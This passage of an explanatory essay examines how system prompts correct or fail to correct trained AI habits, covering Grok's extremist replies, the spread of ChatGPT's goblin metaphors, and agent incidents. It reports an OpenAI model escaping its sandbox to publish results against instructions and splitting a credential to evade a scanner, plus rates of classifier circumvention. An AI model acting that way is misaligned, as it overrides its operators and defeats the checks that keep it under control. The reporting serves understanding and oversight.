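If xAI's account is right, a few sentences in the prompt overcame much of what training had taught Grok about extremist content. The company did not publish the results of its ablations or say how often Grok produced extremist replies. The effect may also have depended on how this particular model was trained. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a complaint about the model as much as about the added sentences.

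There are other possible causes. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that xAI had already added an instruction to Grok's published prompt over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users were complaining of a conservative bias before the worst posts drew attention. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that this followed a prompt change, and that such changes can alter behaviour quickly without a full update of the model. In all these accounts the prompt played a role, but they differ on which lines mattered.

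The recovery also has more than one possible cause. xAI says it restructured the whole system as well as removing the old instructions, and on 9 July it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. So we can't attribute the whole change in Grok's behaviour to three passages.

### Trained habits corrected by prompt

When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users reproduced this, and that the system prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Replacing "Who do you" with "Who should one" in the question produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

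The company responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. It was thus using the prompt as a stopgap until training could correct the behavior, which is also how Breunig interprets the Claude prompts.

The best-documented case of this kind is less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and OpenAI implemented with a system prompt, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

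The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with these creatures higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

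Inoculation prompts often prevented this kind of spread, but they asked for the unwanted trait outright. The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published asked for playful language but not for creatures, so it may have done little to make goblins less surprising. OpenAI suggests the habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, which reused some of the model's answers as examples and made the habit stronger.

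OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. So OpenAI added a line to the Codex prompt that bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line. This is a courtesy to users in the case of goblins, but a removable instruction is a poor place for a rule that users might want to break. OpenAI did not report how well the line worked.

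### Agents that went past an instruction

The stakes are higher when a model acts for hours without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, which required getting out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox.

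The model had both instructions in its context and treated the wrong one as authoritative, so training did not simply override a prompt. OpenAI adds that earlier models were less persistent, found no weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. That wording suggests that some of them had also set out to submit publicly. If so, the instruction had only appeared to work because the sandbox was holding them back.

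OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Although a company can change a prompt overnight or restore old weights in a day, it can't retract what an agent has already made public.

In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into pieces and reassembled it later, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so forgetting can't explain the failure. Forgetting may explain other failures, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which fits the measured loss of compliance in long conversations. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, it stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. Anthropic's chat prompts mention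 a different remedy, an automatic reminder that the company can attach to a user's message in a long conversation.

OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop a session. The monitor resembles filtering more than prompting or fine-tuning. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring together, so its account of the weeks without serious incidents does not show how much each contributed.

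Such reports also leave out how often models follow instructions. The Opus 5 system card comes closer to giving a rate. In internal use, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. It says the model was trying to finish the user's task. At that rate, ten million completions could include up to 1,000 attempts. Anthropic does not say how many of these attempts the prompt had explicitly forbidden.
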